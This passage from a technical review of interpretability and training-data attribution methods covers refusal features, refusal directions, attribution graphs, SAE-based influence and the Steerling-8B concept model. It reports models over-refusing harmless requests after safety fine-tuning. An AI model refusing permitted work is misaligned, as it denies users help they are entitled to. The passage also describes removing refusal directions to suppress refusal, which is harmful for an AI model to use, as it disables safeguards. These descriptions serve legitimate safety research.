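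One of the refusal pairs has the prompt "Compose a story about murdering a warthog". Training on it strengthens the link between violence and refusal, as expected, but also changes the weights of features unrelated to violence. In the table, a positive shift is a shift toward refusal.

| Feature | Shift in weight | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Violent or sadistic scenes | +0.298 | 2.88 |
| Religious and ethnic characterization | +0.532 | 2.03 |
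| Demeaning claims about protected groups | +0.204 | 1.94 |
| Fraud, hoaxes and misinformation | +0.463 | −1.88 |
| Copyright permission | −0.126 | 1.88 |
| Trivia and everyday lookups | +0.944 | 1.78 |

The violence feature comes first only because Habibi and colleagues rank the features by z-score:

z = (this pair's shift − average shift over all pairs) / standard deviation over all pairs

Each z-score uses the average and standard deviation for the same feature, so it measures how unusual a shift is for that feature, not how large it is. The trivia feature's shift was three times as large as the violence feature's.

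The z-scores also change the meaning of the copyright result. The warthog story pair moved the copyright feature toward compliance, which Habibi and colleagues present as a side effect of training on violence. But the z-score is positive, so the average pair moved this feature even further toward compliance.

For another refusal pair, whose prompt is a sexual comparison, Habibi and colleagues rank features by the size of the shift instead. A feature for general harmless questions shifts most, by +2.374, and they suggest that the pair may be teaching the model to be less informative overall. But the shift's z-score is only 0.46, so many other pairs have a similar effect. This looks like a general consequence of training on these pairs rather than a fault in one of them.

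### How well the surrogate fits

All of these shifts are changes in the surrogate's weights, so they are informative about the model only if the surrogate describes it well. Habibi and colleagues tested whether the surrogate could predict, on held-out prompts, which requests the model actually refused:

| Evaluation prompts | Surrogate's accuracy | Always guessing the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|
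| Harmful only | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful only, with equal numbers refused and answered | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |

In the last row, the surrogate gains only 1.6 percentage points. It does worse than a baseline that predicts refusal for every harmful prompt and compliance for every harmless one, even though the 75 features were chosen for separating these two groups. The model refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts and 1.2% of the harmless ones, so this baseline would be right about 81% of the time.

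The individual weights are also hard to interpret. In the first set of prompts, the largest positive weight, +5.12, belongs to a feature for general informational requests. A positive weight suggests that the feature predicts refusal, but in the raw data the feature is negatively correlated with refusal (−0.21). Habibi and colleagues think its weight offsets the negative weights of other features.

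Those negative weights may arise because the regression has no intercept, the constant that would normally account for the average value of Y. Log-probabilities are never positive and feature activations are never negative, so the surrogate can reach a typical prediction of around −28 only by giving many features negative weights. Even a feature with the same activation on every prompt could get a large negative weight, although it could not distinguish refusals from answers.

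This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions. Several features that detect stereotyping have negative weights, which Habibi and colleagues interpret as a gap in the model's safety training. They have separate evidence for the religious and ethnic feature, because the model refused only 32.0% of the 50 prompts that activated it most, compared with 42.9% overall. For the other features, a negative weight alone is weak evidence of a gap.

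Y also can't be the same quantity as the probability in the retraining results, and Habibi and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. A log-probability of −28 is a probability of less than one in a trillion, and they write that the values are low even for prompts the model refuses. In their retraining results, however, the same model gives "I can't" an average probability of 0.631 on harmful prompts.

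Habibi and colleagues agree that their attributions apply to the surrogate, not the full model. But they measured ΔY on the model itself, as the change in its log-probabilities after a real training step. They could therefore check the side effects without any regression, by testing whether training on the warthog story changes how the model answers questions about copyright. They could also ablate one feature at a time and check whether the probability of refusal changes as the feature's weight predicts.

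### Retraining without the flagged pairs

Habibi and colleagues tested whether SMDA can find bad training pairs. They fine-tuned the model on all 200 pairs and on two reduced sets, then had a judge model classify the answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy and recall they report.

| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
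|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74 | 4 | 0.850 |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 | 0.795 |
| 86 pairs removed by score | 96 | 36 | 0.800 |
| 34 pairs removed after human review | 96 | 28 | 0.840 |

Fine-tuning made the model refuse more harmful requests, but also many more harmless ones. Removing pairs after human review undid part of that damage, but accuracy was still slightly below the original model's. The model trained on the remaining pairs did best on a second measure, the average probability of the right kind of response over 5,000 prompts. It scored 0.867, compared with 0.843 for the model trained on all 200 pairs and 0.812 for the original model.

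Automatic removal scores each pair by Σⱼ ΔWⱼWⱼ, which measures whether the pair pushes the weights further in their current direction. Habibi and colleagues treat a high score as a push toward refusal. But the religious and ethnic feature has a negative weight, so the warthog pair's shift of +0.532 toward refusal lowers that pair's score. This may be one reason automatic removal barely helped.

The researchers used the same score to select 48 refusal pairs for human review. Two members of the team looked at the ten features each pair influenced most and marked the pair as misaligned if none was both relevant to the request and moving in the right direction. Their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.57).

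All 34 pairs removed after the review were refusals. That left 66 refusals and 100 helpful answers, and a model trained on fewer refusals would probably refuse less whichever ones were removed. Automatic removal kept the two groups closer in size, at 53 and 61, and changed little. Habibi and colleagues did not run the obvious control, removing 34 refusal pairs at random. They also used only one random seed, and the prompts they used to choose the pairs overlapped with those they used to test the models. They acknowledge all three problems and call the result preliminary.

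The excess refusals may come from the opening statement that the refusals share, rather than from particular pairs. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on refusals from the same safety dataset, with and without an opening statement like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." They tested it on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. In one set of these questions, the model answered 39% after training on refusals with both the opening and an explanation, and 71% after training on the explanations alone. After training on the explanations alone, it still complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in one benchmark and 6% in another. Habibi and colleagues gave all their refusals the same opening, so removing some of the pairs could not remove this cause.

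The helpful half of the data may contribute too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that using Alpaca as the harmless part of safety training consistently leads to strong over-refusal, and that harmless prompts resembling the harmful ones work better.

### More than one direction

If the surrogate is unreliable, the refusal direction may be a better target for attribution, since interventions have already tied it to the model's behavior. Concept Influence could score each training pair by its effect on the projection onto that direction. These scores could miss part of the effect on refusal, because later work has found that refusal involves more than one direction.

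Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradient descent instead of averaging activations. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal. Removing one direction from the activations could weaken another in later layers, even when the two were at right angles. With a stricter criterion that rules out such interactions, they found several independent directions. In Gemma 2 2B, removing at least four of these together suppressed refusal more effectively than removing the original direction.

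The direction also depends on the reason for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of unanswerable questions and of requests that treat the model as a person. Adding any of these directions made the models refuse almost everything, although the wording of the refusals differed. Removing them had much more specific effects. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the direction for any one kind turned at most 14.1% of refusals into answers, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81.1%. The kinds share a core of SAE features, and each also has some of its own.

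Attributing a fine-tuning pair's effect to a single refusal direction could therefore miss what the model learns from that pair about its particular kind of refusal. Steering experiments would not reveal this, because adding any of the refusal directions appears to have much the same effect.

A direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts may also mix harmfulness with refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models encode the two separately, so a model can represent a request as harmful even when a jailbreak makes it comply. SMDA's 75 features were selected for harmfulness, which may be one reason they predict refusal so poorly. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) finds that in models that write out their reasoning before answering, the decision to refuse also depends partly on the written reasoning, so activation directions alone would not fully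 explain refusal in those models.

### Where the direction comes from

Fine-tuning data can explain the refusal direction only to the extent that fine-tuning created it. In OLMo-3-7B, the direction seems to come mostly from training after pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, computed the direction before and after that training and found a similarity of only 0.155. Unrelated directions would rarely exceed 0.07, so pretraining still supplied a weak precursor.

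The precursor may matter more in other models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), adding the direction from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B made a fine-tuned version refuse 85% of inputs, but this worked less well on the final chat version.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an explanation of why refusal training would produce a single dominant direction. It starts with the first word of the refusal. At the last layer, the gradient of the loss on that token is

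g = −u_r + Σₖ pₖuₖ

where u_r is the output vector for the first token of the refusal, and the sum averages the output vectors of all tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. If every refusal starts with "I", every gradient contains the same −u_r, whatever the request was about. Training then pushes the activations for very different requests in a similar direction.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, roughly the number of directions a set of vectors spreads over. For the first tokens of the refusals, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token. If all refusals start with the same token, the stable rank is 1, and if four first tokens are equally common, it is 4. In OLMo-2-1B, the activation changes from training on refusal openings partly matched the model's actual refusal direction. In controlled fine-tuning, more varied openings were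 associated with higher stable ranks and made refusal harder to disable by removing one direction.

This links a property of the training data to an internal direction and then to behavior, with interventions on both the data and the activations. But it concerns the whole dataset, not individual pairs. It also suggests a practical problem for SMDA, whose 100 refusals all begin with "I can't provide this." Much of each pair's effect may come from those shared words. Repeating the experiment with varied openings would make it easier to see what the warthog story alone contributes.

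## Adding the prompt or the image to the trail

The refusal experiments trace a path from training pairs through features to an answer, but they treat each prompt as a single unit. If a model declines to explain how to blow up a balloon, the experiments don't show whether the words "blow up" caused the refusal. A complete trail has to include the part of the input that triggered the behavior.

### From tokens through features to an output

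An attribution graph traces one output back through internal features to the tokens of the prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method first builds a replacement model, in which transcoders replace the MLP layers. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives.

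A transcoder for a single layer tends to relearn features that earlier layers already computed, which fills the graph with duplicates (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*). A cross-layer transcoder instead uses features that can span several layers. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

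Building the graph for a prompt takes four steps:

1. Run the prompt and record which features are active at each token.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and the other nonlinear parts of the computation at their values in this run. What remains is linear, so the effect of one feature on another is a single number.
3. Compute that number for every pair of features, and likewise for the links from the prompt's tokens and to the output token.
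4. Prune the graph. Palit and colleagues keep the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the output, then the edges that account for 95% of what is left.

The strength of the connection between two features is

w = Σₛ eᵀJₛdₛ

Here dₛ is the direction that the source feature writes at layer s, e is the direction that the target feature reads, and Jₛ describes how a change at layer s affects the target's input. Multiplying w by the source's activation gives the source's contribution to that input. For example, suppose a feature with activation 3 writes along (2, 1), an attention head passes half of this to a later token, and the target reads along (1, 2). The dot product is 4, so w is half of that, or 2, and the contribution is 3 × 2 = 6. If the target's total input is 8, this edge supplies three quarters of it.

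Transcoders don't predict MLP outputs perfectly, so Anthropic's graphs include an error node at each layer and token to represent the difference. A path traced back to an error node stops there without reaching the prompt, because error nodes have no incoming edges. The graphs also freeze the attention patterns, so they show what the attention heads moved but not why they attended where they did.

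*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Both groups activate features that promote "Austin". Another path runs from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through Texas. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested the Texas step in the original model by replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento".

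An attribution graph is computed from a model's trained weights and doesn't show how training produced them. The same weights would give the same graph whether the model had learned about Austin from an encyclopedia or from a quiz site.

### Aiming the graph at a concept

A graph for the next token can also leave out things the model represents but doesn't express. In an example from Palit and colleagues, a harassment report quotes a toxic message, and the model continues with the harmless word "removed". The graph for "removed" doesn't directly explain how the model recognized the message as toxic.

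Their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, ends the graph at a concept direction instead of a token. The quantity to explain is the probe score

S = θ · x

where x is the activation at one layer and token. The direction θ is a difference between average activations, like the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Palit and colleagues built such graphs for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. For each concept, they chose the layer at which the score rises most steeply.

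They then tested whether the concept and the next token depend on the same features. Using 50 prompts per concept, they built one graph for the probe score and another for the next token. They removed the features found only in the concept graph, only in the output graph, or in both. The table gives the average probe score in Gemma-2-2B, with the share of prompts whose most probable next token changed in parentheses:

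| Concept | Original score | Concept-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Removing the concept-only features lowered the score for three concepts and, except for truthfulness, almost never changed the token. The reasoning score was negative on every test prompt, so removing features moved it toward zero. Removing the output-only features changed the token in 92% to 100% of cases and barely moved the score.

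The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.2-1B, though the evidence for truthfulness was weak. The truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, and removing its concept-only features (about 11) barely changed the score.

Palit and colleagues go too far in concluding that representing a concept and producing a token use separate circuits, because the two share features. In Gemma, between 46% and 60% of the features in the concept graphs also appear in the output graphs. Removing the shared features cut the truthfulness score by 93% and changed two thirds of the tokens.

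Some of the separation may also come from how the comparison works. Pruning leaves a feature out of the output graph if its estimated effect on the token is small, so removing that feature should rarely change the token. This makes the result less surprising, though it does confirm that the estimates are good. The probe also reads the activation partway through the network, at layer 14 for truthfulness, so features in later layers can't affect its reading.

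The experiment has no control that removes the same number of other active features. The output-only sets contain about 300 to 540 features, compared with 130 to 200 for the concept-only sets, so general damage might explain some of the changed tokens.

The graphs also raise doubts about what the directions represent. One of the most informative features for truthfulness responds to the names of cities and countries, which makes it sensitive to false statements such as "The Capital of France is Berlin". Training data traced to the "truthfulness" direction might therefore be about geography. For sentiment, a feature that appeared in 87 of 100 graphs was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews.

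### When the traced concept doesn't produce the output

These results create a problem for methods, such as Concept Influence, that score training data by its effect on a concept direction. Suppose a model has two internal numbers, and a probe reads the first while the output depends only on the second. A document that raises only the first number gets a high score, even though removing the document would not change the output. The method can therefore link the document to the concept correctly without explaining the model's answer.

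Researchers have to check each output to see whether this happens. In the model trained on bad medical advice, about half of the misaligned answers remained without the persona direction, so data traced only to that direction might not explain them.

Palit and colleagues measured only the next token, so the toxicity result doesn't rule out an effect of the concept on longer answers. A feature that leaves the next word unchanged could still affect a later sentence. For a harmful answer of several paragraphs, the relevant test is to remove the direction throughout the answer and have a judge score the result.

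### From a test image to regions of training images

The next methods start from the training data. Training-data attribution usually returns whole examples, which is unhelpful when only part of an example matters. A photograph of a dog and a sheep might teach an image classifier about either animal.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for the part of a training image that makes it influential. They first score the image by how closely its loss gradient matches that of the test image:

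score = cos(∇L(test), ∇L(train))

They then differentiate this score with respect to each pixel of the training image. A pixel gets a large value if changing it slightly would change the score a lot. The resulting map of pixel values is noisy, so they average the maps from several copies of the image with added noise. Koh and Liang had used pixel-level influence in 2017 to design poisoned training images, but not to explain predictions.

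The map depends on the test image. In a training photo with a person and a dog, the person's region was most influential for a test image labeled "person", and the dog's region for one labeled "dog".

Bacha and George also work through a linear model that learns y = x₁ + x₂. Every training example except one has x₂ = 0. For a test input of (0, t), the calculation correctly gives all the credit to the second coordinate of that one example. But no training example uses both coordinates, so the two weights don't affect each other during training. The gradient cosine ignores curvature, so it can miss indirect effects like example B's in the earlier two-weight model.

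To test the maps, Bacha and George trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos, and set aside a tenth of the training images. For each of 50 test images, they chose the 20 most helpful images from the images they had set aside. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each one, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network for one more step on the result. For comparison, they repeated this with randomly chosen pixels.

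| Pixels kept | Change in test loss, highest-scoring pixels | Change in test loss, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The chosen pixels helped significantly more than random pixels at every level from 10% to 60%. The whole image helped most, so either the discarded pixels matter too or masked images make poor training examples. Random pixels may be too easy to beat, since scattering them across the image breaks up the shapes in it. A randomly placed block of the same size would be a fairer comparison.

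This test takes a single training step on a finished network, although Bacha and George describe it as retraining. Like the tail-patch test for recalled facts, it favors methods that select examples by their gradients. It shows that the pixels can change the prediction now, but it doesn't establish that the network learned the prediction from them.

A planted shortcut provides better evidence because the right answer is known. Bacha and George added a red square to the training images of sheep and fine-tuned a network to tell sheep from cows. The network often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. Grad-CAM, a common input attribution method, highlighted the sheep in a misclassified test image and could not have highlighted the square, because the image didn't contain one. The map of the most influential training image highlighted the square. As the researchers added the square to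 more training images, accuracy on sheep fell and the maps gave the square more importance.

In this case, the cause of the error is not in the input, so input attribution cannot find it. But the method includes no internal component and uses the test image as a whole.

### Splitting an example's influence among features

*Correcting Influence* (Yu, Ghosal and Gan, 2026) inserts a sparse autoencoder into a middle layer of a fine-tuned language model, so that everything the upper layers receive passes through the autoencoder's features. It then divides a training example's influence among those features.

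Let r be the features that are active on the training example. The influence calculation contains the product

P(r) = ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train, r)

where the gradients and curvature cover only the weights above the autoencoder. The share of feature j is

Iⱼ = −rⱼ × ∂P/∂rⱼ

An inactive feature gets a share of zero. (Yu and colleagues describe positive scores as a sign that the two gradients agree, but with this minus sign, a positive total would mean that the training example raises the loss on the test question.)

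Suppose the upper part of the model is one linear layer, and we ignore the curvature and any change in the model's error. Training on an example then changes each feature's weight in proportion to its activation, so a feature's share of the credit is proportional to its activation on the training example times its activation on the test question. If three features have activations of 2, 4 and 1 on the training example and 3, 0 and 1 on the test question, their shares are in the ratio 6:0:1. The second feature is the most active on the training example but gets no credit, because the test question doesn't activate it.

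The example also shows that the method leaves out any effect of training on the lower layers, including on how the features form. The method treats the features as fixed and captures only how training changes the upper layers' response to them. Concept Influence instead omits the layers above the concept direction.

The shares are also approximate because Yu and colleagues use only the derivative at the features' actual values. An exact division would use integrated gradients, starting with all the features at zero. If there were one feature with activation 3 and P were r², the change in P would be 9, but the shortcut would give 18. The shortcut makes the method practical because a single backward pass gives the shares of all the features, which reduced the time for one pair of examples from about 40 seconds to 2 in Llama-3.2-1B. Yu and colleagues save more time by computing the shares only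 for the 1% to 10% of training examples whose gradients best match the test question's.

Yu and colleagues developed the method because they consider the token scores of Grosse and colleagues unreliable. Neighboring tokens are correlated, so a token's score also includes effects of its context. SAE features are much less correlated. In one test, 98.7% of feature pairs had a correlation below 0.1, compared with 2.0% for the raw activations at the same layer. To make the results readable, the method converts the feature scores back into token scores by multiplying each feature's influence by its activation on each token. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the result less precise when several related tokens activate the same feature.

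They tested the feature scores on multiple-choice questions with two models of 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. For each question, they averaged each feature's share over the selected training examples and removed the highest-scoring features while the model answered. With the autoencoder at layer 10 of the Llama model, removing 25 features changed 55.8% of the answers on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and removing 100 changed 96.4%. Removing the most active, most frequent or randomly chosen features had less effect. Keeping only the highest-scoring features preserved more answers than keeping only one of these other sets.

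This supports the link from features to answers, but it doesn't test the link from training examples to features, because the weights never change. A feature for astronomy could be essential to answering an astronomy question even if the selected training examples had taught the model nothing about astronomy.

One of the questions is why the Earth's rotation makes the constellation Orion seem to change position. The most influential training example is a question about when the Earth "rotating on its axis" makes stars appear to move across the sky. One feature, number 1338, is active on "Earth rotating on its axis" and "across the sky". Another is active on "Earth", "causes", "appear" and "daytime". Yu and colleagues see this as evidence of a shared concept rather than shared wording. But the two questions share much of their wording, so a BM25 search might well have found the same example.

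### Linking phrases and image regions

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to models that take both images and text. These models split an image into patches and process them alongside the words. The paper's system, MOSAIC, uses one sparse autoencoder for patches and words, so the same feature can respond to the word "bottle" and to a picture of a bottle.

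A feature in an ordinary autoencoder doesn't necessarily correspond to a distinct object. In one test with a Qwen model, features were active on an average of 68.8% of an image's patches. MOSAIC reduced the average to 12.0%. It groups neighboring patches into regions and penalizes features that spread over many of them. It also trains the features for a phrase to match those for the region that the model attends to most when it processes the phrase. This matching depends on attention, which can point to the wrong region.

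MOSAIC computes influence with EK-FAC and keeps a separate score for each feature at each position:

Aₜⱼ = −rₜⱼ × ∂P/∂rₜⱼ

Here rₜⱼ is the activation of feature j at word or patch t of the training example. Adding the scores over a phrase or region gives that part's share of the example's influence. For a photo of cough medicine, the most influential training examples included pictures of medicine and similar containers. Separate features detected the medicine, the bottle and the wooden surface underneath. MOSAIC also shows where influential features are active in the test image.

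Yao and colleagues tested two small models on image captions, chest X-rays and questions about photos, again by removing and keeping features. On the photo questions, removing the 256 highest-scoring features changed 38.3% of the Gemma model's answers, compared with 8.3% when they removed the most active features. Keeping only the 64 highest-scoring features preserved 75.0% of the answers, compared with 48.3% when they kept the 64 most active.

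They also removed the image and repeated the attribution for the same test examples. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the feature rankings with and without the image had correlations between 0.54 and 0.80, while the rankings of training examples had correlations between −0.80 and −0.56. Yao and colleagues conclude that the image strongly affects which training examples support a prediction but has less effect on the concepts involved.

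The negative correlations are surprising because if the image simply changed which examples mattered, the two rankings should be unrelated, with a correlation near zero. Selection could produce this pattern if a comparison pools the top examples from both conditions. An example near the top of one list will then often be low on the other, even if the rankings are unrelated in the full dataset. Comparing the rankings on a fixed random sample of training examples would rule this out.

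Even without that problem, the experiment tests how the image affects the attribution scores, not whether those scores are right. Removing the image also changes the prediction and its loss, so the two rankings partly measure different things.

### All three links for one output

Only two of these methods cover the input, the components and the training examples for the same output:

| Method | Parts of the test input | Components | Training examples | Intervention |
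|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph for a token | Tokens | Transcoder features | None | Replacing features |
| Concept-Targeted Attribution (Palit and colleagues) | Tokens | Transcoder features | None | Removing features |
| Training feature attribution (Bacha and George) | None | None | Regions of images | One training step on masked images |
| Influence through SAE features (Yu and colleagues) | Tokens | SAE features | Examples and their tokens | Removing or keeping features |
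| MOSAIC (Yao and colleagues) | Phrases and image regions | SAE features | Examples, with their phrases and regions | Removing or keeping features |

Neither Yu and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues checked their scores by retraining. Both acknowledge that their scores only approximate the effects of retraining, and Yao and colleagues leave stronger validation for future work. Their maps of the test input show where influential features are active, which is weaker evidence than showing that deleting those words or patches changes the answer.

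Retraining would be practical here because OpenBookQA has about 5,000 training questions, and fine-tuning a model with 1 billion parameters on them takes little computation. For the Orion question, a researcher could remove the most influential training examples, fine-tune again from the same pretrained model, and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer. Removing the same number of random examples would provide a control.

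Experiments on the same two models could test whether the effect takes the predicted route. The scores attribute the effect to the weights above the autoencoder, so putting the retrained model's upper layers on top of the original model's lower layers should reproduce most of the change. If feature 1338 carries much of the effect, removing it from both models should bring their answers closer together. Deleting "rotation on its axis" from the question should do the same if those words activate the feature.

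## Models and tools built for tracing: Steerling-8B and OLMoTrace

Guide Labs, an interpretability company, designed and trained its language model Steerling-8B for attribution, whereas Yu and colleagues had to insert an autoencoder into a model that was already trained. For any group of output tokens, Steerling-8B identifies which prompt tokens mattered, which concepts contributed, and which training text is similar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

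Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model that generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts as all mask tokens, which stand for missing words. The model fills them in one at a time, beginning wherever it is most confident rather than going strictly from left to right, and finishes each block before starting the next.

### The concept layer

In an ordinary transformer, the final activation h goes straight to the output head, which computes each token's logit as the dot product of h with that token's output vector. Steerling-8B has a concept layer in between, which writes h as a sum of three parts:

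h = k + u + ε

- **The known channel, k,** adds up the vectors of labeled concepts, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. There are over 33,000 of these concepts.
- **The unknown channel, u,** does the same for about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels.
- **The residual, ε,** is whatever the two channels leave out.

At each token, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones.

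To get the labels, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then merged the tags into concepts and trained a smaller model to label the whole corpus, about 11 billion chunks of text. A label indicates that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which word. Training teaches the known channel to predict these labels and the unknown channel to reconstruct the rest of h. It also penalizes overlap between the two channels and randomly drops the residual so that the model doesn't rely on it.

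The output head is linear, so every logit splits in the same way. If w is the output vector of a token,

logit = k · w + u · w + ε · w

For example, suppose h is (5, 3) and the output vector for "bromide" is (2, 1), so the logit is 13. If k is (3, 1) and u is (1, 1), the residual is also (1, 1). The known channel then contributes 7 to the logit, and the unknown channel and the residual contribute 3 each.

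The split is exact, but it would be exact for any set of concepts, because the residual is defined as whatever must be added to make the sum equal h. Exactness is therefore weaker evidence for the chosen concepts than it may seem. If k were (−3, −1), the residual would be (7, 3), and the contributions would be −7, 3 and 17, which still add up to 13. With the residual included, the concept layer passes h on unchanged.

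The evidence that the concepts matter has to come from the size of the residual. Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute values of the three contributions and find that the two concept channels account for 87.6% of the total in the base model and 89.3% after instruction tuning. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, adds that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues compared designs during development, dropping the residual reduced capability so much that they kept it.

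The 87.6% figure also combines the known and unknown channels, so a prediction could score high while depending mostly on concepts that had no label during training.

### Following one answer

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes an audit of a harmful output that gave instructions for making explosive devices. The steps are to identify the concepts behind the text, look up related training documents, and then suppress the concepts. To illustrate these steps with the salt question, suppose Steerling-8B had answered, "You could replace table salt with sodium bromide."

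Steerling-8B scores each prompt token with integrated gradients, using the embedding of the mask token as the baseline. The words "chloride" and "replace" might score highest. The mask token is a better baseline than an embedding of zeros because it appears constantly in training, where the model learns to treat it as a missing word. A model that only predicts the next token usually has no equivalent token.

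The model trained on only the two ends of the path from the mask to the word, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as a series of states it trained on. A point halfway between the embeddings of "chloride" and the mask corresponds to nothing in the training data. An auditor could avoid the path by masking "chloride" and running the model again. However, the model might still predict the hidden word from the rest of the prompt, so a small effect wouldn't prove that the word was irrelevant.

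A concept's contribution to each output token is its activation times the dot product of its vector with the token's output vector. Steerling-8B sums each concept's contributions over the chunk and ranks the concepts by their totals. For example, inorganic chemistry might rank above nutrition.

This ranking uses plain logits, so a concept can rank high even if it raises every token's logit equally. Ranking by the logit difference between "bromide" and "potassium" would avoid this, and the linear output head makes that difference easy to compute.

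**The training data.** The search for similar training text has three steps:

1. Run the chunk through the model and average its activations over the tokens. This gives a vector of 4,096 numbers that combines the known channel, the unknown channel and the residual.
2. Convert it with a small neural network into a vector of 1,024 numbers, the format of the index.
3. Find the training chunks whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it, and return them with their sources.

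The index covers about 11 billion chunks. Guide Labs compressed each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64, reducing the index to 808 GB. To check the compressed index, Madsen and colleagues searched for 1,000 chunks that were already in it, and 96.8% of them appeared among their own top ten results. This shows that the compression works, but not that the search finds the training text from which the model learned an answer.

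The three results concern the same output, but they don't explain one another. The prompt scores explain the logits, not the activation of the chemistry concept. The search uses the average of everything in the chunk, so the documents it returns may have little to do with the highest-ranked concept. Guide Labs could connect the results by using the concept's activation as the behavior measure φ. Integrated gradients would then show which words activated the concept, and an influence function, as in Kowal and colleagues' work, would estimate which training documents strengthened it.

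### What the concepts explain

The exact split covers only the last step of the computation, so it doesn't show how earlier layers produced the concepts. If an early layer determined the word "bromide" and this then activated the chemistry concept, the split would still attribute the word to the concept. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that the entire model is understandable to humans.

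A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. Changing one concept's term in the concept layer while holding the others fixed does change the logits, which partly answers this objection. But the label may not describe everything the concept's vector does. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender, so its label would be misleading even though its contribution to the logits would be correct.

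They tested the labels in two ways. In a human study, raters saw the words most typical of a concept and judged how well different names fit them. The machine-written labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The study covered only 34 concepts and tested the labels before any model had learned them. For the trained model, a judge model compared each label with the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most, and the scores averaged 3.77 out of 5.

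Steering, which injects a concept's vector into the model, tests whether the vector affects the text the model writes. After pretraining, roughly a third of the concepts never activated, however strongly the researchers injected their vectors. Describing the concept in the prompt also worked better overall than steering, scoring 1.156 compared with 1.020 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to injected vectors, and the steering score had risen to 1.148 by the end of this second stage of training.

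That training makes steering more useful but less informative, because a model trained to respond to an injected vector may not use the vector the same way when nobody injects it. Suppressing concepts in the explosives example is a more relevant test because it starts from something the model wrote. It still needs a control, such as suppressing other concepts that are equally active but have low attribution scores.

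### What the design costs

The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. That figure leaves out the work of labeling some 1.5 trillion tokens of text. Madsen and colleagues compare the model with others of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, and conclude that its average score is within about 10% of theirs:

| Model | Base model, average of 7 benchmarks | After instruction tuning, average of 6 benchmarks |
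|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores 11% below the average of the other six. OLMo 2, the strongest of them, is almost 16 points ahead. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B scores 26% below the average of the other five. Instruction tuning also increased the measured dependence between the known and unknown channels from 1.55 to 2.86.

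The benchmarks can't separate the concept layer's effect on performance from the effect of having less compute. To isolate the layer's effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of compute. The layer slightly changed how performance improves with compute, but they didn't find a penalty that grows with scale. This is better evidence than the comparison with other companies' models that any loss in performance from the layer is acceptable.

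### Similar text and influential text

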